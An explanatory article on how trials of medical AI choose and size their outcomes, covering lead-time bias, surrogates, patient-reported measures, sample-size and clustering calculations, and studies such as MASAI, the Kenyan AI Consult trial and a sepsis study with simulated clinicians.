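Cancer statistics often report five-year survival, the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis. An AI that finds cancer earlier can raise this figure without helping anyone, an effect called lead-time bias. Suppose a woman notices a lump at 67 and dies of breast cancer at 70, three years after her diagnosis. If an AI had found the tumour at 63 but treatment had made no difference, she would still have died at 70, but seven years after diagnosis. If the same were true of every patient, five-year survival would rise from 0% to 100%.

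Overdiagnosis, which is finding disease that would never have caused symptoms or death, has a similar effect. Suppose doctors diagnose breast cancer in 100 of 10,000 women, and 40 of the 100 die within five years. Five-year survival is 60%. With an AI, the doctors find the same 100 cancers and another 50 that are harmless. All 50 women with harmless cancers survive, so five-year survival rises to 73% (110 out of 150). But 40 women still die, and 50 have had treatment they didn't need.

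A randomised trial avoids both problems by measuring time from when each woman joins, before anyone knows who has cancer, and by dividing the number of deaths by the number of women who joined. In the second example, it would find 40 deaths per 10,000 women in both groups. A similar problem can arise outside cancer. A sepsis alert may lead doctors to diagnose many mild cases, which lowers the death rate among patients diagnosed with sepsis even if the same number of people die. A trial of the alert should count deaths among all the patients the alert monitored, or among patients who meet a definition of sepsis that the alert can't influence.

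### Cancers that screening misses

Breast cancer deaths take a long time to appear, so the Swedish MASAI trial counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's results for 105,915 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group.

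| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (mostly over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could explain the difference. This was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether AI was worse than the old method by more than a margin agreed in advance, not to show a reduction. The margin was 20%, and AI passed narrowly because the upper limit was 18%. Whether a 20% increase is acceptable is a matter of judgement. At the control group's rate, it would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women, in exchange for less work for radiologists.

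The improvement in sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.031), but the drop in interval cancers explains only part of it. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 of 420 known cancers in the AI group and 260 of 355 in the control group. The AI group therefore had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If the only change had been that the AI caught 11 of the cancers the control group's radiologists missed, sensitivity would have risen to about 77%.

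Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so the other 65 or so need an explanation. The AI may have found some of them early, in which case similar cancers in the control group will appear at a later screening. Others may be overdiagnosed, and part of the excess may be due to chance. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not yet spread into the surrounding tissue and are more often harmless, so overdiagnosis is somewhat less likely to be the main explanation. Following both groups through more screening rounds would show whether the control group catches up.

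MASAI does not show that AI prevents deaths from breast cancer. Interval cancers tend to grow faster and be more dangerous than those found at screening, so a real reduction in them would probably save some lives, and the smaller number of large interval cancers in the AI group is encouraging. But the differences are small, and the confidence interval does not exclude a modest increase in missed cancers. The trial best supports the claim that AI can take over part of the second radiologist's work without many more cancers being missed. A trial measuring deaths would be difficult even with enough time, because screening programmes would probably start offering AI to the control group long before it ended.

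### Composites of events

A composite outcome counts a patient who has any one of several events. It produces more events than deaths alone, so a trial can be smaller. It also suits treatments that could prevent several kinds of harm. *Individualized versus conventional intraoperative blood pressure management among major non-cardiac surgery patients* (Alshammari, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine trials that set blood pressure targets during surgery to suit each patient. In a German trial of 1,134 patients, the composite was kidney injury, heart muscle injury, cardiac arrest or death within seven days, and individual targets made no clear difference to how often it occurred. In a French trial of 292 patients, the composite combined signs of widespread inflammation with failing organs. It occurred in 38.1% of patients with individual targets and 51.7% of patients without them, but deaths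 did not differ.

Composite outcomes mislead when their parts differ in importance, because the mildest events are usually the most common. Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients in each group. In the control group, 110 have a mild kidney injury and 10 others die. In the AI group, 70 have the injury and 15 others die. The composite falls from 120 patients to 85, although five more people have died. Researchers should therefore choose events of similar importance that they expect to move in the same direction, and report each one separately.

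Another approach is to weight the events by their effect on the patient's time. An American trial in the review by Taj and colleagues sent sepsis alerts to pharmacists as well as emergency staff, and counted how many of the next 28 days patients spent alive and out of hospital. A patient who dies on the first day scores zero, while one who stays a day longer in hospital loses only one day. The average was 24.1 days with the alert and 22.5 without. The measure can't show whether a gain came from fewer deaths or earlier discharges, and it counts a day at home in pain the same as a day without pain.

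### When a surrogate can replace a patient outcome

Interval cancers are a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. Researchers use surrogates because they appear sooner or more often than the outcome patients care about, but even a surrogate that predicts that outcome very well can lead to the wrong conclusion about a treatment's effect on it.

The classic example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), whose main results Debra Echt and colleagues published in 1991. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so many doctors prescribed them, hoping to prevent deaths. CAST randomised 1,498 patients to one of these drugs or a placebo, after showing that the drugs suppressed the extra beats in these patients. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs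 had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs probably provoked other, more dangerous rhythms.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice had set out what a surrogate must do if a test of the surrogate is to replace a test of the patient outcome. In practice, researchers check four criteria:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the patient outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the patient outcome.
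4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

The fourth criterion is P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S), where Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the patient outcome. It requires the treatment's whole effect on the patient outcome to go through the surrogate. The drugs in CAST met the first three criteria, since they did affect deaths, though by increasing them. They failed the fourth because, among patients with equally few extra beats, those taking the drugs were more likely to die.

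The fourth criterion is hard to establish. A trial that finds no further difference may be too small to detect one. People with the same surrogate value in the two groups may differ in other ways, because randomisation balances the groups before treatment, not afterwards. Researchers also use surrogates to avoid running a trial that measures the patient outcome, but they can check the criteria only in such a trial.

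Researchers can instead look at many earlier trials and ask whether those with a larger effect on the surrogate also had a larger effect on patients. In statin trials, larger reductions in LDL cholesterol tended to come with larger reductions in heart attacks. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which an AI looked for calcium in the heart's arteries on old chest scans. When researchers told clinicians about the calcium, 51.2% of patients got a statin, compared with 6.9% under usual care. Researchers don't need to prove again that statins lower the risk of heart attacks, but they still need to show that these patients take the pills and are at high enough risk to benefit.

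Agreement across trials may also not hold when a new treatment works differently from the old ones. This risk is smaller for most medical AI than for a new drug, because the AI changes who gets an existing treatment and when. But the risk increases if the AI leads doctors to treat people unlike those in the earlier trials.

### Predicting low blood pressure during surgery

Patients whose blood pressure drops during an operation are more likely to have kidney or heart damage afterwards. Alshammari and colleagues cite a review in which a mean pressure below 60 mmHg for at least ten minutes was associated with a 60% higher risk of kidney injury. The Hypotension Prediction Index, software from Edwards Lifesciences, analyses the pressure wave in an artery and warns the anaesthetist minutes ahead when a drop is likely. The hope is that preventing these drops will reduce organ damage.

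The software seems to reduce low blood pressure. The HYPE trial in Amsterdam randomised 68 patients, 60 of whom completed it. With the software and a treatment protocol, patients spent a median of 8 minutes below 65 mmHg, compared with 33 minutes under standard care. Felippe, Pinho and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries*, pooled 11 trials with 789 patients and found an average reduction of 16 minutes, though the trials varied a lot. In one of them, the software made little difference unless anaesthetists acted on its warnings.

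Effects on patients are much less clear. In the same 11 trials, the risk ratio for kidney injury was 0.81, but the confidence interval was 0.48 to 1.36. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, with 917 patients in 28 hospitals. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of patients with the software and 7.0% without it (risk ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.54 to 1.49). Complications of any kind occurred in 31.9% of patients with the software and 29.7% without it. Five patients died in the software group and four in the other group.

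This trial did not record blood pressure during surgery, because the researchers were mainly interested in what happened to patients afterwards. So nobody can tell whether the software failed to keep patients' blood pressure up, or kept it up without helping their kidneys. Anaesthetists gave drugs that raise blood pressure to more patients in the software group (89% against 77%), so the software did change patients' treatment. But almost half of the control group had another kind of advanced heart monitoring, which may have reduced the difference between the groups.

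The trial's kidney outcome is also partly a surrogate. Staff diagnosed kidney injury when a waste product in the blood more than doubled or the patient passed too little urine, and many such patients recover without noticing it. Only five patients in each group needed dialysis. In their survival analysis, the researchers censored patients without kidney injury on day 7, but about half had gone home by day 6 and staff checked daily only in hospital, so an injury that developed at home could have gone unnoticed in either group.

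Smaller trials that measured both blood pressure and organ damage had conflicting results. One pilot trial, *Proactive Management of Intraoperative Hypotension Reduces Biomarkers of Organ Injury*, found less hypotension with the software and lower blood levels of substances that indicate organ damage. This is the best evidence for using hypotension as a surrogate, but those substances are surrogates too. *Year in Review 2025* describes a trial by Habicher and colleagues in 150 patients having lung surgery, in which the software reduced hypotension but not markers of kidney stress. Five patients had kidney injury with the software and three without, which is too few to conclude anything.

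Trials of blood pressure targets without the software give better evidence on whether the surrogate works. In the nine trials reviewed by Alshammari and colleagues, with 4,017 patients, individual targets raised average pressure by 5.5 mmHg. The risk ratio was 0.88 for kidney injury (0.68 to 1.15) and 0.96 for death (0.63 to 1.46). Delirium (sudden confusion) was clearly less common, with a risk ratio of 0.55. In one trial, 89% of control patients and 3% of those with individual targets had a pressure below 65 mmHg. Despite this large difference, kidney injury was only 28% less common with individual targets, a reduction that chance could explain.

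So low blood pressure meets Prentice's first and third criteria but not yet the second, and the fourth cannot be tested without an effect on patients. Agreement across trials is weak. Critical Care Reviews points out that nobody knows whether low pressure causes the damage or is a sign that a patient is frail or the operation is going badly. If it is mostly a sign, correcting it would help little. The trials do not rule out a modest benefit to the kidneys, but for now a trial that shows fewer minutes of low pressure supports only a claim about blood pressure.

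### Patients' own reports

Pain, tiredness, anxiety and the ability to get dressed or go to work matter a great deal to patients but may not appear in their records. Researchers measure them with questionnaires, usually within weeks or months. One widely used questionnaire, the EQ-5D, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression.

PRETREAT, a large Dutch trial, used a model that predicts low blood pressure during surgery to sort patients into three risk groups, each with its own pressure target. Its main outcome was a patient questionnaire about disability six months later, on which a higher score is worse. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) reports average scores of 17.7 with these targets and 18.2 with routine care. The researchers had planned to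 include 5,000 patients but stopped early because they put the probability of a benefit at 0.1%. They presumably meant a benefit large enough to matter, since the average score was slightly better with the personalized targets. None of the 23 secondary outcomes differed clearly either, so the patients' reports agreed with the counts of complications and deaths.

Most AI trials are not designed to collect outcomes reported by patients. In *The role of patient-reported outcome measures in trials of artificial intelligence*, Pearce, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2023) examined 627 AI trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov and found that 152 (24%) planned to use at least one measure reported by participants. Only 77 planned to use one as a primary outcome. The 24% overstates how many trials planned to have patients report on their health, because it includes ratings of how easy the software was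 to use and how patients experienced their care.

The share depends on who uses the AI. It was 54% for tools that patients use themselves, such as phone apps, but 8% for tools that health professionals use and 6% for diagnostic AI. Hadida Barzilai and colleagues found no patient-reported outcomes in 11 randomised trials of AI for heart disease. Omitting them is sometimes reasonable, since a questionnaire would add little to a trial of whether software measures a heart correctly. It is harder to defend when the AI leads to more biopsies or more drugs, because patients have to live with the worry and side effects.

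People who know they received a new technology may report feeling better because they expect to. This is a serious problem for an app that patients use, but less so for an alert that only the doctor sees, because researchers can often avoid telling patients which group they are in. Missing answers are harder to deal with, since the sickest patients are the least likely to return a questionnaire.

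An AI that saves lives can look harmful if researchers measure quality of life only among survivors. Suppose that 90 of 100 control patients survive, with an average quality-of-life score of 70 out of 100. In a similar group of 100 patients, an AI saves the 10 who would have died, and they have an average score of 30. The average among survivors is then 70 in the control group and 66 in the AI group, so the AI seems to have made life worse. If researchers give patients who died a score of zero, the averages become 63 and 66. They need to choose the scoring before they see the results, and they should report deaths separately, because not everyone will agree on how to compare a death with a life in poor health.

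## How many patients each outcome needs

The number of patients a trial needs depends mostly on how common its primary outcome is and how much the AI changes it. Researchers have to estimate both before they start. An outcome that matters a great deal to patients may require more participants than any group of hospitals could recruit.

### The basic formula

For an outcome that each patient either has or doesn't have, the number of patients in each group is roughly:

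n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

In this formula, p₁ is the share of control patients researchers expect to have the outcome, and p₂ is the share they expect with AI. z₁ depends on how often researchers will accept finding a difference when there is none. Most accept 5%, which makes z₁ 1.96. z₂ depends on the power, the chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they assumed. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84, and for 90% it is 1.28. The part in square brackets reflects how much the two shares vary by chance.

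Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a trial needs about four times as many patients to detect a difference half as large. With 80% power, a trial would need about 1,000 patients to detect the improvement in prompt antibiotics at the Thai emergency department (60.1% to 68.4%). It would need about 24,000 to detect the drop in deaths in the Taiwanese ECG trial (4.3% to 3.6%).

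### Patients who share a clinician or hospital

The formula assumes that patients are independent of each other, but patients of the same doctor tend to get similar care. In a cluster randomised trial, researchers therefore multiply the number of patients by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here, m is the average number of patients per cluster and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters. The same correction applies when physicians each answer several written cases.

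Even a small ρ matters when clusters are large. With 90 patients per doctor, the design effect is about 1.4 if ρ is 0.005 and 2.8 if ρ is 0.02, so a trial that assumes the lower value when the higher one is correct will plan for about half the patients it needs. Tishkovskaya, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation*, warn against taking ρ from a single earlier study. Their pilot trial had only 12 clusters, and its estimate of ρ, which was zero, was too imprecise to use. They instead combined 34 estimates from 16 trials, giving more weight to those that experts thought most relevant.

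Their list also suggests that clinicians' behaviour can cluster much more than patients' outcomes. In an Australian trial in 19 stroke units, ρ was 0.018 for death or dependency after 90 days, but 0.156 for whether staff checked a patient's swallowing within a day, presumably because some units had made this a routine and others had not. This isn't a general rule, since an American trial found a ρ of 0.005 or less for its measures of care. But where clinicians' behaviour does cluster more, clinician measures lose part of their size advantage. However many patients a cluster contains, it provides no more information than 1/ρ independent patients, which is about 56 when ρ is 0.018 and about six when it is 0.156. A trial of swallowing checks would need more stroke units, because adding patients at the same units would hardly help.

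### The Kenyan trial's calculation

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics run by the company Penda Health. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere, saw patients with or without a tool called AI Consult. It uses GPT-4o to check the record as the officer types, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death.

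The researchers expected failures to fall from 2% to 1%. They wanted 80% power, assumed a design effect of 1.5 and allowed for losing 10% of patients. The table shows the formula's results for these assumptions and for two smaller effects.

| | Failures, 2% to 1% | Failures, 2% to 1.5% | Death or hospital admission, 0.4% to 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients per group | 2,315 | 10,790 | 54,750 |
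| Both groups | 4,630 | 21,580 | 109,500 |
| Multiplied by 1.5 for clustering | 6,950 | 32,400 | 164,200 |
| Divided by 0.9 for losses | 7,700 | 36,000 | 182,000 |

The trial planned for 9,000 patients, about 90 for each of 100 clinical officers, which is more than the 7,700 given by the simple formula. A common correction for small numbers of events would raise the 7,700 to about 8,400, and the remaining 600 or so may be a safety margin.

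The last column uses the trial's observed rates of death or admission, which together affected only 31 patients. While the trial was running, its sponsor asked two outside academics how much larger it would have to be to add these events as another primary outcome. Agweyu and colleagues report that the academics' answer was more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, put the number at about 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. These figures are lower than 182,000 but of the same order of magnitude, and a different allowance for clustering could easily explain the gap, since the formula gives about 140,000 with a design effect of 1.15.

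### How an effect gets diluted

Halving all treatment failures was an ambitious target for a tool that changes care in only some visits. Suppose an AI gives advice in 20% of visits, the clinician needs the advice in half of those, and follows it in half of the visits where it is needed. Care then changes for 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% of patients. If the change cuts these patients' failures by 40%, which would be impressive for a drug, total failures fall by 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%, so a failure rate of 2% becomes 1.96%.

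This assumes the 5% are at average risk. An AI that finds the patients most likely to come to harm can have a much larger effect, as the second column shows. The last row uses the Kenyan allowances for clustering and losses.

| | Patients at average risk | Patients at eight times the average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients whose care changes | 5% | 5% |
| Their risk of failure without AI | 2% | 16% |
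| Their share of all failures | 5% | 40% |
| Fall in total failures | 2% | 16% |
| Failure rate with AI | 1.96% | 1.68% |
| Patients needed | 6.3 million | 92,000 |

Before choosing a patient outcome, researchers need to estimate what share of bad outcomes occurs among patients whose care the AI will change. They can often do this by running the software for a few weeks without showing clinicians its output.

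*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study of a version of Penda's tool, AI Consult, by Penda and OpenAI, which makes the underlying model. Half of the clinicians saw the tool's alerts, while the software only logged them for the other half. Once Penda had coached its staff to use the tool, about 20% of visits in the AI group ended with an unresolved red alert, compared with 40% in the control group. The tool therefore seems to have changed something in roughly 20 of every 100 visits. If those patients were at average risk, preventing every failure among them would reduce total failures by 20%, not 50%. Patients with red alerts are probably at higher risk, and yellow alerts may have changed care too, but halving the failures still looks optimistic.

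Some advice also makes care worse, which shrinks the net effect further. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from 2024, when the clinics used an earlier version of the tool. In 118 records, a risk in the clinician's first notes no longer appeared in the final notes, but 67 records ended up with a harmful recommendation from the AI. If the harms were as serious as the risks removed, care would improve, on net, in about 3.5% of visits instead of 8%.

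Trials can reduce dilution by comparing only the patients who triggered an alert with those in the control group who would have triggered one. In the study by Korom and colleagues, the tool cut diagnostic errors by 16% across all visits and by 31.5% in visits with a red alert about the diagnosis. But this comparison is fair only if the alert doesn't depend on the clinician's behaviour. During the study, clinicians with the tool learned to avoid red alerts, and the share of their visits that started with one fell from 45% to 35%. The visits that still triggered alerts may have been harder or may have involved less attentive clinicians. The Taiwanese trial avoided this problem because its software scored the ECG before any doctor had reacted to it.

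Dilution affects clinician measures much less. If care changes for the better in 5% of visits, the share of visits with appropriate care might rise from 70% to 75%. Detecting this takes about 2,500 patients before allowing for clustering, compared with 3.8 million for the drop in failures from 2% to 1.96%. Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, made the same kind of comparison for heart attacks, using two imaginary hospitals that differed in how often they used proven treatments such as aspirin. The accompanying editorial, *Assessing the quality of care*, explains that death rates responded little to quite large differences in care, even under ideal conditions.

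Researchers who measure only clinicians' decisions can need even fewer patients if they compare two decisions for each patient. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two Nigerian clinics draft a care plan for each patient, then revise it if they wished after seeing an AI's feedback. Physicians at the clinics assessed both plans without knowing which was which. If the feedback leads health workers to correct eight plans in every 100 and spoil three, such a study needs about 340 patients to detect the five-point improvement, again before adjusting for clustering. This design can't compare patients' outcomes under the two plans, because each patient can receive only one of them.

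### Effects too small to detect may still be worth having

Lilford, Chilton and colleagues, in *Evaluating policy and service interventions*, argue that many cost-effective changes to health services have effects on patients that no study could detect. The AI in the Kenyan tool, for example, cost about four cents per patient. If it reduced failures from 2% to 1.96%, it would prevent four failures in every 10,000 patients for $400, or $100 each. Many health systems would consider that a bargain, even after adding the cost of software and training.

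A weakness of this argument is that a small harm would be just as hard to detect. If failures rose from 2% to 2.04%, a trial of 9,000 patients would almost certainly miss it. Even when a tool is very cheap, researchers still need some reason to think that the changes in care are good ones, so they again have to rely on linked evidence. For effects this small, a process measure may be the only outcome that can give an answer.

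### Ways to afford a patient outcome

Enrolling patients at higher risk usually reduces the required sample size the most. Detecting a 25% drop in failures takes 36,000 patients if the control group's rate is 2%, but about 6,700 if it is 10%, with the same allowances for clustering and losses. However, the result may not apply to ordinary patients, and the AI may be less useful for people who are already so ill that staff are watching them closely.

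Trials that enroll only high-risk patients can struggle to find enough of them. In *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulate a trial of Mirai, software that predicts breast cancer from mammograms. Women in the top 5% of risk would get either an extra MRI scan or ordinary mammography. If the risk of the outcome were 2% and MRI reduced it by 30%, the trial would need 20,392 women, with one in five getting the MRI. Because only 5% of women would qualify, more than 400,000 would need a mammogram first. Equal groups would reduce the number enrolled to about 14,600 but increase the number of MRI scans from 4,079 to 7,300, and each scan costs $1,500. This design tests whether MRI helps the women the AI flags, but doesn't show what happens to those it clears.

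Taking outcomes from registries or hospital records also saves money, and can make an extra patient almost free. But records mostly contain deaths, admissions and diagnoses, and leave out symptoms that a patient never reported. Routine contact with patients can leave large gaps too. Penda's staff phone patients eight days after a visit, and in the study by Korom and colleagues only about 39% responded. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group said they were not feeling better. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 49,000 responses even without clustering, and the study had at most about 15,000. In the same study, 5,666 visits were enough to detect a reduction in clinicians' errors. The Kenyan trial lost far fewer patients because its researchers kept calling those they couldn't reach, but this adds to the cost of every patient.

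Randomising whole hospitals makes it practical to include everyone the AI monitors. It also prevents doctors in the control group from picking up habits from colleagues who have the AI. But extra patients from the same hospital add little information. With a ρ of 0.018, 20 hospitals with 100 patients each provide as much information as about 720 independent patients. With 2,000 patients each, the total rises from 2,000 to 40,000, but they provide only as much information as about 1,080 independent patients. Comparing each hospital with itself over time, as SCREEN did with its wards, recovers some of the lost information, but researchers then have to separate the effect of the AI from everything else that changed during the trial.

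A continuous outcome, such as a quality-of-life score, uses more information than a yes-or-no outcome. The number of patients per group is 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/d², where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely patients' scores vary, and d is the difference in average scores. If σ is 20 points and d is 2, a trial needs about 3,100 patients in total. Dilution also applies to continuous outcomes. If the AI changes care for 5% of patients and each of them gains 10 points, the average rises by half a point, and the trial needs about 50,000 patients. A small difference in averages is also hard to interpret, because it could mean a large benefit to a few people or a trivial one to many.

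Finally, researchers can pool several trials. This works best if the teams agree beforehand to measure the same outcome in the same way, but it takes longer because they have to wait for the slowest trial to finish. If the trials tested different software, the pooled result is an average that may not apply to any of the products. Small trials may also include too few patients even when pooled, as with the 11 trials of the blood pressure software described earlier, which together were too small to settle whether it protects the kidneys.

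### When the model is replaced before follow-up ends

Most of these approaches take time, and a developer may replace the model before the results arrive. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and its results appeared in a journal about a year later. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" because newer models are likely to reason better.

Nercessian and colleagues propose reusing data from the old model's trial. Researchers run the new model on the old trial's records and keep the patients whom both models flag. They then recruit new patients mainly from those whom only the new model flags. The overall effect is a weighted average:

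effect = c × (effect in patients both models flag) + (1 − c) × (effect in patients only the new model flags)

Here c is the share of the new model's high-risk patients whom the old model also flagged. It was 46.6% for Mirai and an earlier model from the same team. If a trial of the earlier model, of the same size, were already complete, the Mirai trial could reuse 9,503 of its 20,392 patients and save about $2.9 million in scans. If the earlier trial were only half finished, the Mirai trial could reuse 4,751.

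The saving depends heavily on how similar the models are. Two sepsis models that differed only in their inputs had an overlap of 64.8%. Mirai's overlap with a model that measured breast density was 2.5%, so almost nothing would carry over from one trial to the other. The patients, outcome and care after a flag must also be the same in both trials. If more high-risk women now take tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent breast cancer, the old control group no longer represents current patients.

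Reusing patients from the first trial can also bias the second trial's result if the first overestimated the benefit by chance. This is a particular concern because developers are more likely to continue with a model whose first trial went well.

The method suits software that flags patients for a fixed action such as an MRI. It is harder to apply to a tool like AI Consult, because two language models can raise the same red alert but give different advice, and the clinician may follow one model's advice but not the other's. For such tools, researchers could keep the same version throughout a short trial, or allow updates and test the service as a whole. Allowing updates keeps the result relevant for longer, but nobody can say which version produced it.

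## Designing one trial that measures both

A trial with enough patients to detect a difference in deaths can usually record clinicians' decisions for little extra money, since hospital records already show when staff ordered tests and gave drugs. Designing the trial is harder, because a fair comparison of patient outcomes may not be a fair test of clinicians' performance, and researchers have to decide in advance what they will conclude if only one of the two improves.

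### The study that introduced dual-centred trials

In the sepsis study *AI.vs.Clinician* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 125 clinicians from 14 medical centres in southern China made 7,500 diagnoses. The study ran from December 2022 to May 2024, according to BenchCouncil, which published it. The researchers took 3,000 cases, half of them with sepsis, from a public database of American hospital records and froze each record at one point in the patient's stay. For two-thirds of the sepsis cases, this was when sepsis began, and for the rest it was three hours before or after.

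Clinicians first saw the patient's history and basic measurements such as temperature and blood pressure, usually along with an AI's estimate of the chance of sepsis. They gave a preliminary diagnosis, and could then open more detailed test results before giving a final diagnosis. Each clinician judged six cases under each of ten conditions. The table shows which group of patients the researchers used for each condition.

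| Advice | Model's type and accuracy hidden | Model's type and accuracy shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | Group 1 (no model to hide) | |
| Random predictions | Group 1 | Not tested |
| Neural network, AUC 0.75 | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Neural network, AUC 0.85 | Group 1 | Group 3 |
| Neural network, AUC 0.95 | Group 1 | Group 4 |
| Cox model, AUC 0.95 | Group 1 | Group 5 |

Clinicians saw the advice in every condition with a model. These conditions differed in whether clinicians also knew which model the advice came from and how accurate that model was.

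The random predictions are a sham model, like the placebo in a drug trial. Clinicians might do better with any advice, because a second opinion makes them check their own. Comparing real advice with random advice controls for that effect.

The clinicians' diagnoses had an AUC of 64.45% without AI and 67.82% with random advice, a gain of 3.37 percentage points. The real models added between 1.95 and 10.9 points, so at least one helped less than random advice. Gao and colleagues conclude that if a trial compares AI only with no AI, any advice might have produced the improvement it measures. They also found that clinicians were more accurate with a model they knew had an AUC of 0.85 (69%) than with one they knew had an AUC of 0.95 (66%).

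Of the two models with an AUC of 0.95, the neural network led clinicians to recognise sepsis 45.2 minutes earlier than they did without AI, while the Cox model delayed recognition by 4.4 minutes.

### What the sepsis study can support

Gao and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the clinicians' results. With 750 diagnoses in each condition, about two-thirds of them correct, the margin of error on a difference between two conditions is roughly five percentage points either way. Random advice could therefore have lowered accuracy slightly or raised it a good deal. Practice could also explain part of the gain if clinicians mostly judged the cases without AI first. The difference between 69% and 66% is well within the margin too, but chance is unlikely to explain a gain of 10.9 points.

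The AUC labels are misleading because they come from a separate set of patients. On the cases that the clinicians judged, the network labelled 0.85 had an AUC of at least 0.98 and the one labelled 0.95 had an AUC above 0.99, according to *AI.vs.Clinician*. So the researchers were comparing two nearly perfect models and telling clinicians that one of them was mediocre. The Cox model, also labelled 0.95, scored 0.92 for sepsis that was already present and 0.98 for sepsis in the next three hours, so the models whose detection times were contrasted were not equally accurate. But 0.92 is still a high AUC, and clinicians saved no time with that model.

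The clinicians who knew they had the best network still got about a third of their cases wrong. If the network's yes-or-no predictions were nearly as good as its ranking of patients, the clinicians would have done much better by copying those predictions.

The detection times are also hard to interpret. Each record was a fixed snapshot, so clinicians could not follow a patient who was getting worse and recognize sepsis sooner. The times presumably reflect which snapshots, early or late, clinicians called sepsis. The researchers also used different patients when they showed the accuracy than when they hid it, so any difference between the two conditions may partly be due to the patients. They formed the patient groups at random, which limits this problem, but they could have avoided it by showing the accuracy to half of the clinicians and using the same patients throughout.

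The most serious gap is that the study measured no patient outcomes. The patients had left hospital or died years earlier, so nothing clinicians entered during the study could change the 90-day death rate of about 13% among those with sepsis. Gao and colleagues infer a survival benefit from other research, in which earlier recognition led to earlier antibiotics and earlier antibiotics led to fewer deaths. This is linked evidence, and even its first link rests on records of past patients.

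The form of the trial's registration number also suggests that the team registered it in 2024, at least a year after it began, so readers can't be sure which outcomes the team chose beforehand. Despite its name, the trial focused on evaluating clinicians, and it had unusually thorough controls. To measure both clinician performance and patient outcomes, researchers have to follow patients in live care, as the Kenyan trial and a Chinese trial of stroke care did.

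### Simulated clinicians

Gao and colleagues used the first 6,000 diagnoses to build VC-MedAI, a program that imitates clinicians. One part generates virtual clinicians with a realistic mix of ages, ranks and departments. The other predicts what each would diagnose, how long the diagnosis would take and which test results they would open. The researchers tested the program against 1,500 new diagnoses that real clinicians had made with the Cox model, which was not in the program's training data.

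The program predicted clinicians' final diagnoses with an AUC of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.84), and its average accuracy was within about 3% of theirs. It also correctly predicted that the Cox model would save no time (a change of −0.077 hours, compared with −0.074 for the real clinicians). Gao and colleagues conclude that an AI that does well with virtual clinicians will probably do well with real ones. They see simulation as the equivalent of animal studies for drugs. A developer could use simulation to check every update without running a new trial, which would partly solve the problem of software that changes before a trial ends.

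Many of the effects that matter are no larger than the simulator's 3% error. Random advice added 3.37 points and the least helpful real model added 1.95, so a simulator with this error can't reliably tell a model that helps clinicians from one that doesn't. The test was also fairly easy, because the same 125 clinicians took part in both stages and half of the new diagnoses were for patients in group 1, whom clinicians had already judged in the training data. Even so, the simulator was off by around 25% on how long clinicians took and how many results they opened. The researchers built a second version, without patient data, for use with other diseases, but they tested it only on sepsis.

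Virtual clinicians can only repeat the kinds of behaviour found in their data. The real clinicians who supplied that data each judged 60 cases on a screen, so the simulation cannot show whether nurses will ignore an alert after a month of false alarms. It also cannot show whether patients recover. Simulation therefore cannot replace a trial, but it may help developers choose between versions of a display before real clinicians see them, which is how *SimClinician* (2025) presents it.

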